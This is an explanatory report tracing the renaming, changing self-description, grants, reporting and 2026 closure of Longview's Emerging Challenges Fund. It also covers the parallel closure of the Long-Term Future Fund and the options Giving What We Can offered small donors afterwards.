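GWWC handed the fund's communications over to Longview in November 2023. The handover seems to have been rather improvised. According to Townsend, GWWC was still considering several options for the fund's future when it began its evaluation, so it was unsure whether to assess the fund alone or all of Longview's grantmaking. Longview then agreed to take full ownership, but GWWC was still slow to decide the evaluation's scope, which Townsend called a mistake.

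GWWC wrote to past donors about the handover and the new name on 28 November. Townsend said that this "does not represent a material change to the fund's grantmaking" and mainly meant that Longview would publish its own grant reports.

Neither organisation seems to have given a public reason for the name Emerging Challenges Fund. The closest is an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum that same week. Barnes (2023), in *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, listed the renaming among several signs that organisations in the movement were talking less about longtermism and more about global catastrophic risks. Barnes, who had commented on a draft of GWWC's evaluation, guessed that "PR concerns about longtermism" explained almost all of these changes. Townsend answered that GWWC had stepped back to evaluate Longview, not because of "brand association", but this did not explain the new name.

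Barnes presented the PR explanation only as a guess, and a general trend is weak evidence about any one organisation's motives. Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy, whose writing Barnes had cited as another sign of the trend, replied that PR was not her main reason. She had drafted the piece in the summer of 2022, had come to expect powerful AI sooner, and thought that many people doing outreach mostly wanted to talk about catastrophic risks anyway.

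Barnes also argued that it is somewhat deceptive for an organisation that works on pandemics for the sake of the distant future to win supporters by talking only about catastrophes. Concern for the distant future and concern for people alive today can also favour different grants. Many longtermists think a disaster that kills everyone is far worse than one that kills 99% of people and lets humanity recover. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today will see much less difference, and might want to fund protection against the smaller disaster.

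A commenter named Vanessa, who worked on technical AI safety and was not a longtermist, replied that people like her were already in the field and that the broader wording would bring in more of them. Her argument seems stronger for this fund, because Longview published its grants and someone who had never heard of longtermism could have supported nearly all of them.

### From the long-term future to global security

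In early 2024, after the fund changed its name, its managers still told Giving What We Can that they supported organisations "working to safeguard the long-term future of humanity". The one small change was that the case for a grant now had to be one that "most donors will understand", whether or not those donors were interested in longtermism.

After the fund was renamed, Giving What We Can (GWWC) kept the long-term future as an aim on its page for the fund. A later version of the page, *Longview Philanthropy*, kept that aim and added a sentence about "global security risks from emerging technologies". GWWC eventually removed the old aim. In the last version of *Longview Philanthropy* before the fund closed, the word "longtermist" appeared only in an answer about what other funders might do with the money they saved.

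Longview Philanthropy's own rewrite, in the post that accompanied its 2024 report, went further and mentioned longtermism only to note the fund's former name. Longview told donors that new technologies would "pose significant challenges to global security" over the next decade, through cyberattacks, engineered pandemics and strain on democratic institutions. It now described the fund's particular strengths as speed and a willingness to fill "funding gaps that other donors cannot or will not fill".

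This nearly reversed the founders' warning that many of the grants would be fungible. GWWC left that warning on its page, so a donor who read to the end in 2025 would have found both messages. They could both be true if only some grants filled real gaps, but the donor had no easy way to tell which ones.

In its November 2025 appeal, *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF*, Longview mainly argued that the fund was convenient, because donors could support good organisations without studying each one's budget and track record or working out whether somebody else would fund it. Longview also stressed that it had a "pre-capitalized fund", so the money was ready before it was needed.

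Besides reassuring newcomers, the large number of donors could help grantees show their independence from "major funders and industry actors". The founders' example in 2022 was a group promoting longtermist ideas, but by 2025 the typical case was a group trying to influence the regulation of AI companies.

None of this drew much attention on the forum. The launch announcement scored 276 from readers' votes, and the 2025 appeal scored 45. All the comments on the appeal were about Longview's private funds for larger donors, particularly whether its Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on the possible welfare of AI systems, was focused on the right work.

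### Did the grants change with the words?

The fund's grants changed less than its description did, and they began to change earlier. The only grant for longtermist ideas as such, which Giving What We Can announced in the first round, went to Rethink Priorities. The August 2023 grants all went to the three main causes, before the fund changed its name. The Council on Strategic Risks received money both before and after the name change.

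Some evidence suggests that the fund did move towards gaps that others left. Five of the eight grants from 2023 went to projects that also received money from Longview's partners or its nuclear fund. Among the 2024 grants, Longview marked only the one to Pacific Forum as shared. These labels don't cover money from other foundations, so they cannot show that the remaining projects would otherwise have gone unfunded.

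The emphasis on speed was new and probably came from the urgent grants to the six EU groups. Townsend's assurance that the grantmaking would stay much the same proved fairly accurate, except that a growing share of it went to AI.

Longview's reporting is harder to judge. Townsend had asked it to give donors a more even-handed account of its grants than GWWC had given. In the 2024 post, Longview reported the results of the previous year's grants, but it summed up each in a few words and mentioned no disappointments in these summaries. The summary for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had received $100,000, reads "Shaped the Biological Weapons Convention". That is a large achievement for a grant of this size, and a donor would want to know who else had contributed.

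### Longview closes the fund

Longview's closing notice is undated but seems to be from the summer of 2026, because in it Longview thanks GWWC for four years of partnership and sets a deadline of 30 September for gifts already on their way. The fund stopped accepting new donations, and GWWC was to contact people who had set up recurring ones. Longview planned to publish a final grant report later in 2026 but does not seem to have done so by early December.

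In a one-sentence explanation of the closure, Longview Philanthropy said that running a public fund across several causes "requires sustained time and attention" and that its comparative advantage was in advising major donors. In other words, its staff could do more good by spending that time advising them instead.

This is easy to believe, because the ECF's reported income for 2025 was at most about 3% of the money that Longview directed that year. One client who gave $100,000 contributed as much as 80 of the fund's donors at the August 2023 average. The client might need a lot of personal advice, but Longview didn't have to find a project it could justify publicly or write a report that 2,000 strangers would understand.

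The list of fund managers also supports this conclusion, because all four had other demands on their time. Simran Dhaliwal was Longview's chief executive. Carl Robichaud and Matthew Gentzel worked on its nuclear programme and managed the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund together. Zach Freitas-Groff investigated AI grants and ran the Digital Sentience Fund.

The fund probably didn't close for lack of donors. Longview didn't mention a shortage, and 2025 seems to have been the fund's best year, although a large part of the money came through GWWC's Risks and Resilience Fund. In November 2025 Longview was still asking for donations to spend on organisations it would investigate in 2026. In the same post it said it expected to direct still more money overall that year, so the competition for its staff's time was already visible.

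Small donors could still give to Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund through GWWC's website after the ECF closed, and Longview had described that fund as open to everyone in 2024. This suggests that the difficulty was in running a fund that was both open to the public and spread across several causes. The nuclear fund covers one subject, which its managers already work on every day. The ECF needed the AI and nuclear teams to agree on how to divide a small amount of money, and by the end none of its named managers specialised in biosecurity.

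### The Long-Term Future Fund closes as well

Donors lost the obvious alternative at almost the same time, when EA Funds announced the end of the LTFF on 11 August 2026. The LTFF was much larger than the Emerging Challenges Fund. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million.

The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had decided to leave. In EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, Caleb Parikh, who had led it, gave several personal reasons. When the LTFF began, few others made grants in AI safety, but by 2026 many did, and more were preparing to give away the wealth of AI company employees. Parikh also doubted that full-time grantmaking was a good way to develop deep knowledge of the field. The managers had other projects they thought more valuable. For example, Oliver Habryka had started Lightcone Commons,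 a platform through which several funders choose and pay for projects together.

Parikh's last reason was friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed EA Funds. Some of the grants Parikh was most excited about, such as those to individuals, companies or projects close to political advocacy, created legal work for the Centre and risks to its reputation. Parikh had begun to avoid grants that would be difficult for the Centre. Parikh thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to be limited by it.

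Parikh argued that EA Funds shouldn't give the LTFF's name to new managers, because donors had trusted particular people and a new team would inherit a reputation it hadn't earned. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance would go to existing applicants and other longtermist projects, with the old managers making the final decisions. The other $0.9 million or so would help start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

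At Longview, by contrast, the grantmakers stayed and only their work for small donors ended. But in both cases the people running the fund thought they had better uses for their time, and neither group complained of a shortage of money.

### What small donors could do next

Longview directed its donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, though it said it had "not evaluated it in depth". The advice was awkward because GWWC had split that fund's money between the ECF and the LTFF, and now had no recommended fund left to give it to.

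GWWC had hoped to find replacements in 2026. According to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026), GWWC approached eight possible evaluators, and only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was available and ready. GWWC aimed to finish that evaluation by December. If the result was good, it would recommend the nuclear fund and probably give it part of the donations received from October onwards. It did not expect to give the fund all of them, because many of its donors were also worried about other risks.

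The rest would wait for a larger set of evaluations in early 2027, which would include the Transformative AI Fund. Someone who gave in October 2026 might therefore see no grant until the following spring. GWWC preferred this to a quicker but less informed choice. If none of the candidates was good enough, its own researchers would pick projects with help from outside experts, which is close to the job it had asked Longview to do in 2022.

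For people who didn't want to wait, Giving What We Can named three funds that it listed but did not recommend, because it had not yet evaluated them. The Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund and the Transformative AI Fund each cover one main subject. The Transformative AI Fund supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where these overlap with AI. It is also closer to the LTFF than to the ECF, as it mostly makes grants of less than $150,000 to people starting something new, and EA Funds warns donors that most of these grants will achieve little or nothing. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which GWWC had first hoped to evaluate in 2024, was the only one of the three not built around a single risk.
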